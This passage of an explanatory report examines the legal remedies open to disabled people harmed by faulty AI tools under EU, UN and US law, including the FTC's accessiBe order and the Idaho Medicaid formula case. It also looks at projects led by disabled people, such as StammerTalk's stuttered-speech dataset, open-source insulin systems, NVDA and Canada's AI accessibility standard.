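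The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has the widest reach. Under Article 4(3), governments must "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. Article 9 requires governments to ensure that private companies serving the public take accessibility into account. Both duties fall on governments, so a company that designs an app without consulting blind people does not itself break the convention. A complaint would be stronger against a government programme that chose the app without consulting blind people's organisations.

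If her country has accepted the convention's Optional Protocol, she can complain to a UN committee, but normally only after trying the national courts. The committee can find a violation and recommend changes, but it cannot make the app company pay her. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but has never ratified it, so Americans cannot use this route.

The European Accessibility Act is a 2019 directive that EU countries have applied since 28 June 2025. It covers a fixed list of consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-readers, cash machines, banking, e-books and online shopping. Visual description apps are not on the list. Smartphones must work with screen readers, and a website that sells a description app must be accessible, but the directive sets no standard for the accuracy of the app's descriptions.

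Consumers can enforce the European Accessibility Act before a court or a national authority, and disability organisations can act for them with their consent. This right does not cover public procurement, so a disabled person could not use it to challenge how a public programme bought an app. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt, and others can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. Some businesses may also keep using older equipment to provide their services until June 2030.

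Verma, Barbareschi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disability, Differences, and Diversity* that laws like this may remain symbolic unless someone holds companies to account, and that firms may treat compliance as a checklist. They cite a 2025 survey in which 94.8% of the million most popular web pages failed the usual accessibility guidelines. The survey predates the directive's start date and includes sites from outside Europe, so it shows how much work remains but not how well the law is working. The warning comes from a proposal for a conference meeting and is not based on a study of enforcement.

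Article 16 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them meet EU accessibility rules, but this duty is narrower than its wording may suggest. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but not apps that describe photographs. Such an app could count as a medical device, because European medical-device law covers products intended to compensate for a disability. Even then, the AI Act would treat it as high-risk only if it needed an outside safety check before sale, and many simple devices do not need one.

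The high-risk duties have also been delayed. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. This is a fair reason for delay, since a company cannot easily comply with a requirement nobody has spelled out. But the accessibility duty was delayed with the rest of the high-risk rules, although accessibility standards already existed.

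The AI Act requires firms that supply general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them, such as the app company, what the models can and cannot do. Those companies can complain to the European Commission if they think a model supplier has broken the rules. The blind woman has no such right to the model's documentation. She can report a suspected breach to a national authority, which may investigate but will not compensate her.

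The new EU Product Liability Directive provides for compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The 1985 directive still applies to apps sold before that date, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. A major update after the date might bring an older app under the new rules.

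Several parts of the directive fit her problem closely. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her account is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. When judging safety, courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and the particular needs of the group it is for, such as blind people who rely on an app because they cannot see a label.

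The directive also makes it easier to know whom to sue. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model's owner, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim against its importer or authorised representative.

She could still lose. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so it would not have helped the person whose captions gave the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. If the company kept no record of her conversation, it has nothing to disclose, and it is unclear how a court would treat that. It is also unsettled whether one wrong answer among thousands of right ones makes an app defective.

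The company might also argue that she was hurt by information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours, following advice in an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly printed "hours" instead of "minutes". The court held that a newspaper containing bad health advice is not a defective product. An app that misreads a label seems different because its function is to read accurately, whereas nothing was wrong with the newspaper as a physical object. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

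### American law

An American in her position would have more laws to choose from but less chance of compensation under most of them. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids disability discrimination by employers, state and local governments and businesses open to the public, but it does not set quality standards for products sold to disabled people. It can require an app company to make its service usable by blind customers, though courts disagree about whether this applies to businesses that exist only online.

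The pharmacy must communicate effectively with blind customers, for example by reading out the label or supplying it in braille. A public programme has a similar duty, and still has it if it hires a contractor. If the programme gave her an app instead of the human reader she had asked for, and relied on the app to give her important information, she might have a good claim against the programme. In a private lawsuit against a business such as the pharmacy, the federal ADA allows a court to order changes and award legal fees, but not damages. Some states' laws do allow damages. Courts can also award damages against public bodies, generally for intentional discrimination.

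The FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or mitigate a disease or condition, so an app described as a general aid for everyday tasks may not qualify. A warning not to use the app for medicines may therefore help the company avoid regulation as well as complaints. If the app is a medical device, the company must report serious injuries the app may have caused, and the FDA can order a recall. Patients cannot sue to enforce federal device law. For the riskiest devices, those that went through full FDA approval, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* also blocks many claims under state law.

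That leaves ordinary state injury law, in which the status of software is unsettled. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling came early in the case, but a blind user could make similar arguments against an app company and the owner of the model it uses.

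Consumer-protection law is about honesty more than safety. The FTC Act prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. Only the FTC can sue under it, so a user who thinks a company lied about its app can file a complaint and hope the agency takes it up.

### The accessiBe case

Users' complaints did help bring about one such case. accessiBe, a company with Israeli and American arms, sells a website overlay called accessWidget. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had promised since 2019 that the overlay would immediately meet 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites. It also promised that AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours and then rescan the site daily. Governments commonly require WCAG's middle level, AA. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

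Blind people found that many sites with the overlay still did not work. In the FTC's examples, a screen reader announced a picture of filet mignon as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and a five-star rating as a "previous" button. A mortgage calculator showed sighted visitors a 20% down payment, but a blind visitor heard only the word "text". Some visitors who used a keyboard instead of a mouse got stuck in a search box. Testers at accessiBe had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

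The company also paid for reviews that looked independent. It gave the site Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for one and approved the text before publication, and it paid $850 for another on UX Planet. It sometimes asked publishers not to label the articles as sponsored. It also hired a marketing firm to push criticism further down Google's search results. A website owner who researched the product before buying might therefore have read accessiBe's advertising without knowing it, and missed what blind users were saying.

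Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and author, was among those who complained to the FTC, according to *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (Feingold, 2025). Feingold, a lawyer who has represented blind people since 1995, told the agency that she had heard from countless blind people, including students and librarians, whom overlays had shut out of websites. She added that accessiBe's products interfere with the tools blind people already use. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) points to software and guides that people had published for blocking the overlay. Feingold and Roselli are long-standing critics of overlays, but people seem unlikely to block a tool that is helping them.

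The FTC's *Decision and Order* against accessiBe became final on 21 April 2025, after a 3-0 vote. It required the company to pay $1 million and bars it for 20 years from claiming, without reliable evidence, that its automated tools can make any website meet WCAG or keep it compliant. accessiBe must also disclose its links to reviewers and tell buyers that its overlay does not fix pages hosted elsewhere, such as an outside payment page. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has tested them.

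The order treats the website owners as the people accessiBe deceived. accessiBe must hand over customer information so that the FTC can repay "all purchasers or subscribers", and it must give customers the warning about outside pages before they pay. In January 2025 the FTC had also described those it was protecting as companies looking for help with compliance. A blind woman who could not book a table because of a faulty reservation form gets no refund, because she had not paid accessiBe or received any promise from it. Any money left after refunds can go to related purposes such as consumer information, but the order does not entitle disabled people to any of it.

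This follows from the law the FTC used. A deception case concerns a false claim and the people who relied on it, who in this case were mostly shops, restaurants and estate agents. Disabled people's difficulties were the evidence that the claim was false. The order may still help disabled people if website owners repair their sites instead of buying overlays, but it does not require anyone to repair a website.

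The FTC (2025) replied to dozens of comments on its order against accessiBe, including one from the National Federation of the Blind, which supported the order. Several commenters thought $1 million was too little to deter the company. Roselli wanted accessiBe to acknowledge disabled people's feedback and to state in its marketing that the overlay does not make sites compliant. The agency declined, explaining that the order matched the advertising claims it had challenged. In his concurring statement, Commissioner Ferguson (2025) took no position on whether disability law makes a website owner responsible for the outside pages its site depends on, since Congress had made other agencies responsible for that law.

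The $1 million was small even for the customers it was meant to compensate. accessiBe had claimed on its home page that 167,743 businesses trusted it. If that many customers shared the money equally, each would get about $6, a little over 1% of the price of a year's standard subscription. The company may have inflated its customer numbers, and not all customers will receive a refund, but even a tenth as many would get only about $60 each.

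accessiBe said publicly that it disagreed with the allegations and had settled to avoid a long legal process. Companies do settle weak cases for that reason. But accessiBe also said that the complaint had not challenged its technology's ability to make websites compliant, which is hard to reconcile with the several pages of the complaint about sites where the technology failed. The company now advertises an advisory board of disability organisations that it says directly shapes its plans. Knowing whether the board can stop a launch or publish its objections would show how much power it has.

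A blind visitor can still sue the owner of the website. Feingold cites figures from UsableNet, an accessibility company, showing that plaintiffs sued more than 1,000 businesses with overlays or similar widgets in 2024. The cost falls first on a small business that may have believed it was doing the right thing, and reaches the vendor only if the business takes action against the vendor.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

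Disabled people in Idaho challenged faulty software in court, and the courts mostly agreed with them. The software was a formula that set care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. They qualified for places in institutions but chose to live at home or in the community with help paid for by Medicaid. In 2011 the state sent notices cutting many of the budgets. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the cuts were as high as 40% and that the state refused to reveal its method, calling it a "trade secret".

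The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the formula worked. An assessor interviewed the person and a relative or guardian, then recorded how much help the person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. The software started with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one woman in 2011, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

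The state had built the formula badly. It started with 3,512 people's records, and about 1,300 were so plainly wrong that staff threw them out. Others had missing information, and one listed a budget of $24 million. In the end the software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. The state estimated that the formula gave too little to as many as 15% of participants, or around 540 people, but had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished staff reviews of disputed budgets, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at.

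The appeal system could not make up for these errors. A person could win a higher budget only by showing a risk to "health and safety", a phrase the state had not defined. The state did not explain its refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody was paid to help them appeal. Participants could read the answers in the assessor's scoring booklet but could not copy them or use them at the hearing, because a publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, owned the copyright and feared copies would hurt its sales.

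Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that all this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before a government takes away something a person is entitled to. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much a better procedure would help and what it would cost the government. Care budgets were vital to the participants, the risk of error was high, and better procedures were affordable. He also thought the court could protect the publisher by limiting who saw the booklet. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans to fix and regularly test the formula, define "health and safety", let participants use the booklet in appeals and make sure each of them had a competent helper.

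The court rejected the participants' claim that budget limits were discriminatory in themselves, and it left the state to design a better formula. Progress since then has been very slow. The case began in January 2012, and the parties settled much of it in 2016. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up, and as of November 2025 Idaho still had no fair replacement formula. In the meantime, the earlier injunction restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

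The case bound Idaho because the constitutional right to due process limits what governments can do, and the participants already had a legal right to their benefits. Private vendors do not owe their customers due process. The booklet's publisher was not a defendant, and the judge ordered the state to make the booklet available. If an app company refuses to explain why its product gave the wrong dose, a blind user cannot sue it on those grounds. But if her public programme cut her hours with a human reader based on a software assessment that the app was enough, she could demand the reasons and a fair hearing.

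A court can still influence a vendor through its public customers. Idaho later considered another assessment tool, which 20 states and the District of Columbia were using. The tool's publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. A federal judge refused to let Idaho keep the manual from them, and the ACLU of Idaho concluded that the state must either allow its release or choose another tool. The publisher could still keep the manual secret, but it risked losing Idaho as a customer. A public programme that buys description apps could apply the same pressure without a court order by refusing to buy from companies that will not keep records or explain errors.

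### What winning is worth

The blind woman with the broken wrist may have a good case and still not find a lawyer. Suppose her treatment and lost wages come to $6,000 and she has an even chance of winning. A lawyer who takes a third of any award would earn $1,000 on average, and hiring an expert to examine the model would cost far more. A company can therefore make many mistakes that cause moderate harm without being sued.

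Laws that make the losing defendant pay the winner's legal fees change this calculation. In the Idaho case, the judge awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234.26 for their first four years of work. Recovering fees made it practical to contest budgets that few individuals could have afforded to challenge. The participants also sued as a group, so one investigation of the formula served thousands of people. Users of a description app would find it harder to sue together over injuries, because each photo, error and accident is different. They could more easily join together over a shared problem, such as false advertising or a safety filter that stops the app from reading certain labels to anyone.

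Other people may want a correction more than money. If the woman's complaint led the company to test its app properly on medicine labels, it could prevent more injuries than any payment. None of the laws she could use gives her a simple right to a correction. An agency such as the FDA can require changes, but only if it has authority over the product and decides to act.

### The makers' case

Companies can argue that the cause of an accident is often uncertain. The woman might have fainted even on the correct dose, the label may have been smudged, or she may have misheard. It would be unfair to hold an app company responsible for every fall among its users. But the company can reduce this uncertainty much more easily than she can. With her permission, it could keep each photo for a few months, along with the app's answer and the model version, in a form only she could release. This record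 would also protect the company when the app had been right.

Makers also point out that they warn users. Several description tools advise users not to rely on them for medicines, and it is reasonable to hold people who ignore this advice partly responsible if they have a safe alternative. Yet many of the regular users that Garg and colleagues surveyed relied on AI to read medicine labels. A company that knows this should design for it. Its app could, for example, refuse to give a dose unless two readings agree, and suggest calling the pharmacist when they don't. Under the new European directive, a company cannot use its terms of service to remove its liability to an injured person. A clear warning may still count in the company's favour when a court judges what safety people could expect, and the injured person's own carelessness can reduce their compensation.

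The most serious worry is that liability will drive useful tools off the market. Small firms may be unable to get insurance, and a large one could simply block all questions about medicines. Many blind users would be worse off, since some have no one to ask and even an imperfect reading often helps. There is little evidence on how likely this is, because the new European rules have barely begun to apply. The directive reduces the risk somewhat by covering only injury and certain other losses, so a company will not have to pay whenever its product describes a shirt wrongly. Volunteers who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

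Public programmes could reduce the risk further by sharing it. A programme that pays for thousands of subscriptions could insure against injuries itself. Or it could require the app company to answer every complaint first, then recover the money from the model's owner if the model was at fault. Either would raise the price somewhat, but the woman would have one place to complain, and the companies would have to settle between themselves who was at fault.

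## What changes when disabled people build or direct the technology

A legal claim starts after a product has failed, and at best it wins money or a correction. Disabled people who build or direct a product can decide much earlier what it should do and how to test it. How much they decide varies a lot, even among projects that call themselves inclusive.

### Four degrees of control

| Degree of control | What disabled people decide | Example |
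|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback | What to say about a product; the maker decides whether to act | Players who send game developers comments on Discord |
| Co-designing | Some features or rules, in a project that others usually start and run | Rules for labelling English stuttered speech |
| Setting the goals | Which problem to solve and what counts as success | StammerTalk's collection of Mandarin stuttered speech |
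| Owning the result | Who may use, copy or change it, and whether it continues | Open-source insulin systems and the screen reader NVDA |

Makers are free to ignore feedback, and the feedback itself can be misleading, because people who have always had poor service may rate a poor product favorably. Tang and colleagues cite De Meulder, a deaf scholar, who notes that many deaf people have coped with bad interpreting all their lives. They may treat a signing avatar as one more style of signing to learn to understand. A developer who asked only whether they could follow the avatar might conclude that it was good enough.

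Researchers usually use "participatory design" to mean co-design, in which future users help decide what to build as well as test it. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes rules for labelling English stuttered speech that researchers wrote with people who stutter. The largest public English dataset of stuttered speech has no transcripts and labels only whole clips, and another well-known one adds artificial stutters to fluent speech. According to Tang and colleagues, speakers also judged the labels on their own recordings in uses that mattered to them, such as captions. Some cared more about whether captions would make other people more aware of stuttering than about whether the labels caught every stutter. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this preference, although the researchers had still chosen the task.

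Giving disabled people more control does not guarantee a better product, so the projects they run need testing like any others. Blind programmers can write a bad screen reader, and a company can make a good one by listening well to blind users without putting them in charge.

### A speech dataset run by people who stutter

StammerTalk, an online community for Chinese-speaking people who stutter, has hundreds of members and about ten volunteers, but no formal budget, full-time staff or legal status. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes how the group built a collection of stuttered Mandarin speech. The idea came up in December 2022 in an online conversation between StammerTalk's core team and one of the paper's two authors. Earlier research had found that speech recognition made three to four times as many errors on stuttered speech as on other speech, and developers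 had no representative dataset of stuttered Mandarin to improve it with.

Rong Gong, a co-founder of StammerTalk who works for a speech technology company, led the project. Anyone who identified as a person who stutters could take part, whereas projects run by outside experts commonly screen their contributors. Gong and Lezhi Wang, a data scientist who also stutters, recorded all the sessions over video calls. In each session, the contributor talked with them for about half an hour and read voice commands aloud for another half hour. By December 2023, 70 people had taken part, and each was paid 100 yuan (about $14).

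Gong also wrote the labelling rules. He adapted English guidelines, asked speech researchers and other people who stutter for comments, and decided that transcripts should keep the stutters. A Chinese data company did the labelling for free. Its staff did not stutter and had never labelled such speech, so Gong corrected their work through three trial rounds. He thought the result was very good for labellers who do not stutter, but he was still not satisfied with parts of it. StammerTalk set the rules but did not fully control the labels, because it could not pay people who stutter to write them.

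Talking to someone else who stutters put contributors at ease, so many stuttered less than usual. This was pleasant for them but made the recordings less typical of situations such as a job interview. Gong and Wang sometimes asked people to stutter on purpose or asked them less comfortable questions. Of 49 contributors who answered a question about difficulties, 17 named deliberate stuttering. Since people may hide their stutter from researchers who do not stutter, a good dataset probably needs more than one setting.

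In a survey of contributors, 52 of 55 said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the session. Some may have been polite, because Gong had invited each of them personally and handed out the payments for the survey. One of the two researchers also stutters and has personal ties to StammerTalk's organisers. Still, the interest in taking part was real, as more than 40 people signed up within days of the first announcement.

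Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) introduced the recordings as a dataset in *AS-70* and found that existing models, including Whisper, made considerably fewer errors on stuttered Mandarin after fine-tuning on it. The conversations are a better test than the voice commands. Contributors read from a common set of commands, so a fine-tuned model may do well on them partly because it was trained on the same sentences. *Our Collective Voices*, a later study of 50 hours of speech from 72 people, also used the recordings to measure and reduce speech models' bias towards fluent speakers.

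StammerTalk's organisers disagreed about who should get the recordings. Gong wanted to release them under a non-commercial licence. Wang thought the group should share only analyses and models, because contributors had talked about intimate parts of their lives and voice data laws differ between countries. The organisers had cut out personal details and encouraged contributors to use false names, but a voice can still identify someone. StammerTalk made the dataset available to researchers, and Wang co-wrote the paper that introduced it. A small group with no legal status would have trouble stopping a company that broke the licence.

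Contributors may also want a say after they are recorded. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed advocates and surveyed people who stutter in the United States and China. In both countries, people wanted openness about how others use their speech, regular communication without having to ask, and strong privacy and security.

AImpower, an American non-profit that helped StammerTalk, has since begun a similar English dataset with foundation money and aims to collect about 50 hours. The British charity STAMMA's notice, *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*, offered contributors £35 for a one-hour session, more than three times what StammerTalk could pay. AImpower also helps the much larger Speech Accessibility Project to recruit, as *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025) announced. People who stutter may gain more from that project because it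 reaches more developers, but they have less control over it than over a dataset of their own.

### Insulin systems built by people with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes have built the best-tested example of user-made technology, a system that adjusts insulin doses automatically. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much glucose damages the body over years, while too little can make a person lose consciousness. Many people with diabetes do not call themselves disabled, though American disability law generally covers them.

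The system uses a sensor under the skin to measure glucose, a pump to deliver insulin through the skin, and an algorithm, often on a phone, to adjust the dose every five minutes.

Suppose a woman's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, her target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. One unit from an earlier dose is still active. The algorithm predicts that this unit will bring her down to 150, so she needs another (150 − 110)/50 = 0.8 units. If she forgot the earlier dose, she would calculate (200 − 110)/50 = 1.8 units, and taking that much would bring her to about 60, which is dangerously low. Real algorithms also allow for food and for whether glucose is rising or falling. Five minutes later the algorithm repeats the calculation with a new reading, so it can correct for a wrong dose.

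Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner developed an algorithm that linked a glucose sensor to older insulin pumps. They published the code and instructions in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022), so that anyone could build the system. The older pumps were useful because they accepted commands from other devices. Medtronic recalled pumps of this kind in June 2019 because a stranger nearby might also have been able to send them commands. WHILL's wheelchairs later had the same weakness.

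*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a 24-week randomised trial of the software in 97 patients, 48 of them children aged 7 to 15 and 49 aged 16 to 70. Of these, 44 used a version of the open-source system on an Android phone. The other 53 had an insulin pump and a glucose sensor that did not communicate with each other, so they had to adjust the insulin themselves. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks.

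| | Open-source system | Pump and separate sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 44 | 53 |
| Time in target range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in target range at the end | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Severe low glucose, or ketoacidosis (a dangerous result of too little insulin) | None | None |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Children and adults gained about equally. Lewis was one of the researchers, and everyone knew which treatment each patient had, but the main result came from glucose sensors, so neither is likely to explain so large a difference.

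The evidence on safety is weaker because the trial was small. When none of *n* people has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which for 44 people is nearly 7% over six months. Two people using the open-source system left the trial because of connection problems.

The trial tested the algorithm more than the practice of building one's own system. Participants used a modified version of the software and a pump that was not yet on sale, with a research team in charge, so the trial provides little evidence about mistakes people might make at home. 2 Minute Medicine's *Open-source automated insulin delivery is effective in management of type 1 diabetes* notes that few participants had low incomes and that many already had fairly good control of their diabetes. The trial also compared the open-source system with a manual one. In an editorial quoted by Drug Topics'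 *Open source automated insulin delivery systems may lead to glycemic control improvement*, Brown observed that people using automated systems of various designs spend about 70% to 75% of the time in the target range. The open-source system did about as well, but the trial did not show that it was better.

Regulators have been cautious, with reason. In 2019 the FDA warned patients against unapproved devices and algorithms after a patient's equipment responded to falsely high glucose readings by giving too much insulin. The Hospitalist reported in June 2022 that at least one open-source algorithm was under FDA review. In January 2023 the agency cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that the non-profit Tidepool developed from software written by people with diabetes and their families. The clearance covered only Tidepool's version of the software. Tidepool also needed a pump maker's cooperation to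 get the app to patients, and the first pump that used it went on sale in the United States in 2025.

Companies now sell several automated insulin delivery systems, so fewer people need to build their own. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) points out that people who do build one must find a doctor willing to learn from them and support them. They can inspect and change almost everything, but if a dose goes wrong they may have nobody to hold responsible. This is a fair exchange for some people, but it would be a bad one for someone who had little choice, for example because her insurer refused to pay for a commercial system.

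### NVDA, a free screen reader

NVDA is a free screen reader for Windows. Michael Curran, a blind Australian, began writing it in 2006, and he and James Teh, who is also blind, founded the non-profit NV Access to support it. NV Access relies on donations, money from technology companies and sales of training materials. Its staff decide what goes into the official version, while volunteers contribute code and translations. Anyone can write an add-on, for example to make an inaccessible program work, and the licence lets anyone copy NVDA and develop a separate version. Users can carry it on a USB stick, so they do not depend on what a school or employer has installed.

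WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* reports answers from 1,780 people in July and August 2026. About 33% named NVDA as their main screen reader on a computer, and 55% named JAWS, its commercial rival. NVDA's share rose from 3% in 2009 to 41% in 2019, when it overtook JAWS, but fell from 38% in 2024 to 33% in 2026. About 59% commonly used NVDA, often alongside another screen reader. NVDA's share varied greatly by region.

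| Region | Respondents | Mainly use NVDA | Mainly use JAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 931 | 15.6% | 72.5% |
| Europe | 477 | 42.3% | 42.8% |
| Asia | 106 | 77.4% | 17.0% |
| Africa and Middle East | 88 | 83.0% | 13.6% |
| South America | 64 | 67.2% | 18.8% |
| Australia and Oceania | 47 | 29.8% | 59.6% |

More than half of the respondents lived in North America, so the overall figure reflects that region more than the world. If each of the six regions counted equally, NVDA's share would be about 53% and JAWS's about 37%. This is not a reliable world estimate either, because anyone could answer the survey and some regions had few respondents, but it suggests that NVDA matters most where people or institutions have less money. Among NVDA users, 24% gave cost as their main reason for choosing it, compared with 1% of JAWS users. NVDA is more than a cheap substitute, since 97% of its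 users were very or somewhat satisfied, compared with 96% of JAWS users.

Most people who use NVDA cannot program, so they can report a fault but have to wait for someone else to fix it, as they would with a commercial product. They are still better off because some of the developers rely on the software themselves, and because others could legally take over the code without the owner's permission if NV Access closed, though they would need money and skilled people.

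### Making tools with AI

Naomi Saphra's voice-control system depends on her experience as a programmer. AI coding assistants can now write small programs from a plain description, which should let many more people adapt software to their needs. Checking the result can be the hard part. Someone who asks for a program that runs a long task from one switch can press the switch and see whether it works. A blind person who builds a web form can test it with her screen reader, but may not know that two labels overlap on the screen. If she builds an app that reads medicine labels, she can't tell whether it has read the dose correctly.

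Standard 3D modelling programs rely on sight, which makes designing physical objects harder for blind people. Those who make 3D models typically write them as code. A blind person can easily instruct AI tools that turn text into a 3D shape, but she cannot see the model they return. *Beyond Being Accurate*, whose lead author, Gene Kim, is a blind engineer, investigates whether spoken descriptions could substitute for seeing the model.

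Kim first worked with 12 sighted people who described models to him while he shaped copies in clay. They had trouble giving enough geometric detail until they and Kim agreed on terms and a way to say which side was which. The researchers turned these methods into scripts. In the main study, sighted researchers acted as an AI assistant, using the scripts to answer questions from 10 blind and low-vision people. The participants also made clay copies, then asked for one change to the design as if instructing an AI model. The objects came from the most popular designs on Thingiverse, a site for sharing models.

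Participants could form a general idea of an object but usually could not specify changes to it well. To edit a model, a person needs to know about features she may not think to ask about. Someone who wants a longer handle, for example, needs to know if there is a hole where the extra length would go. Even accurate answers to her questions can therefore leave her unable to make the change. The researchers conclude that descriptions alone are unlikely to be enough.

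The study may understate what is possible, because only two of the 10 participants had made 3D models before, sessions lasted an hour at most, and the researchers could not go beyond their scripts, whereas an AI model can answer new questions. The assistants also could not see the clay, so they could not correct a misunderstanding. Another system, A11yShape, combines AI descriptions with the model's code, and four blind and low-vision programmers completed 12 models in its first tests. A maker can also print an object and feel it, which is the most reliable check but takes time and material for each attempt. These findings suggest that AI tools will help blind makers most when they can check the results by touch or through code.

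### Canada's standard

Governments can also tell companies to involve disabled people. In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal agency, published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which it calls the world's first standard on the subject. The agency says disabled people make up at least 30% of the experts on its technical committees, and it pays disabled members to take part.

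An organisation that follows the standard must:

- make it possible for disabled people to work in every role, from creating datasets to overseeing a finished system, which means that the design tools must also be accessible;
- seek disabled people's views in all decisions about designing, buying or customising an AI system;
- pay disabled people or their organisations fairly to test the system's accessibility before anyone uses it;
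- agree on what level of risk is unacceptable with national disability organisations;
- report results separately for disabled people and keep a public register of harms.

Some of these rules would have changed cases described earlier. The multinational company would have had to include paid testing by disabled people in its launch reviews, instead of depending on whether an analyst thought a problem looked "extra bad". A public programme choosing a visual description app would have had to consult blind people and include in the contract a right to end it if accessibility got worse.

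The rules are weaker on who makes the final decision. Seeking someone's views is only the first degree of control, and an organisation could pay well for advice and then ignore it. The standard requires that disabled people have a place in governance and decision-making, but it sets no number of seats and gives them no veto. It only recommends having disabled people on boards and among the staff. The rule on unacceptable risk is the strongest, because the organisation cannot set that limit alone. The standard does not define "fairly compensated", so a company could offer a small gift card and claim to comply.

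Nobody in Canada has to follow the accessibility standard for artificial intelligence unless another law or a contract requires it. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it, and the law firm Baker Botts confirms in *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* that no other Canadian authority can either. The agency can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which might lead to binding rules for federally regulated organisations. Until such rules exist, the most direct way for buyers to make the standard binding is to require it in their contracts.

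The agency chose to regulate processes more than technical details because AI changes quickly and disabled people's needs differ. This is sensible, but it makes compliance harder to check. It is much harder for an inspector to find out whether a company's meeting with disabled people affected the product than to confirm that the meeting took place.

### Unpaid work and upkeep

Gong and Wang received no money for the StammerTalk dataset, and Gong paid some of the contributors himself. Both had full-time jobs, so they recorded in the evenings and at weekends, and only once or twice a week. If each session took three hours, including scheduling and file handling, 70 sessions took 210 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $6,300 of unpaid work, more than six times the roughly $980 that contributors received. This estimate excludes work on the labelling rules, training the labellers and legal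 work.

They did gain something from it. Gong wanted the experience of running such a project from start to finish, and Wang thought having it on her CV would make it easier to tell colleagues about her stutter. Most contributors cared more about helping the community than about the $14. But willingness to work for nothing is a poor reason for a company not to pay, especially if it later profits from the recordings. Relying on unpaid work also limits who can take part, because people with two jobs or little energy cannot volunteer every weekend. Most of the contributors surveyed were under 35 and most had already received some support for their stutter, so they did not represent everyone who stutters.

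Tang and colleagues point out that many people who stutter find it distressing to listen to their own speech, which they must do to check its labels. Paying them is fairer than asking them to work for free, but it does not remove the distress. A team can also let people choose tasks that do not involve their own recordings.

Projects run by disabled people can also end because the people running them get tired, ill or busy. NVDA has lasted 20 years, and it kept going after Teh left NV Access for a job at Mozilla because the organisation had paid staff. A tool that one person writes with an AI assistant has no such organisation behind it and may stop working at the next phone update. That would be a nuisance for someone using it to control the lights, but dangerous for someone using it to control insulin. Funders who want user-made tools to last should pay for years of maintenance as well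 as the first version, as buyers should with commercial products.

### When disabled people disagree

Disabled people do not all want the same thing, so putting some of them in charge does not settle every question. Tang and colleagues give the example of a video meeting, where blind people may want to keep their cameras off for privacy while deaf people may need to see faces. Software can't fully satisfy both, and a team with only blind or only deaf members might never notice the conflict.

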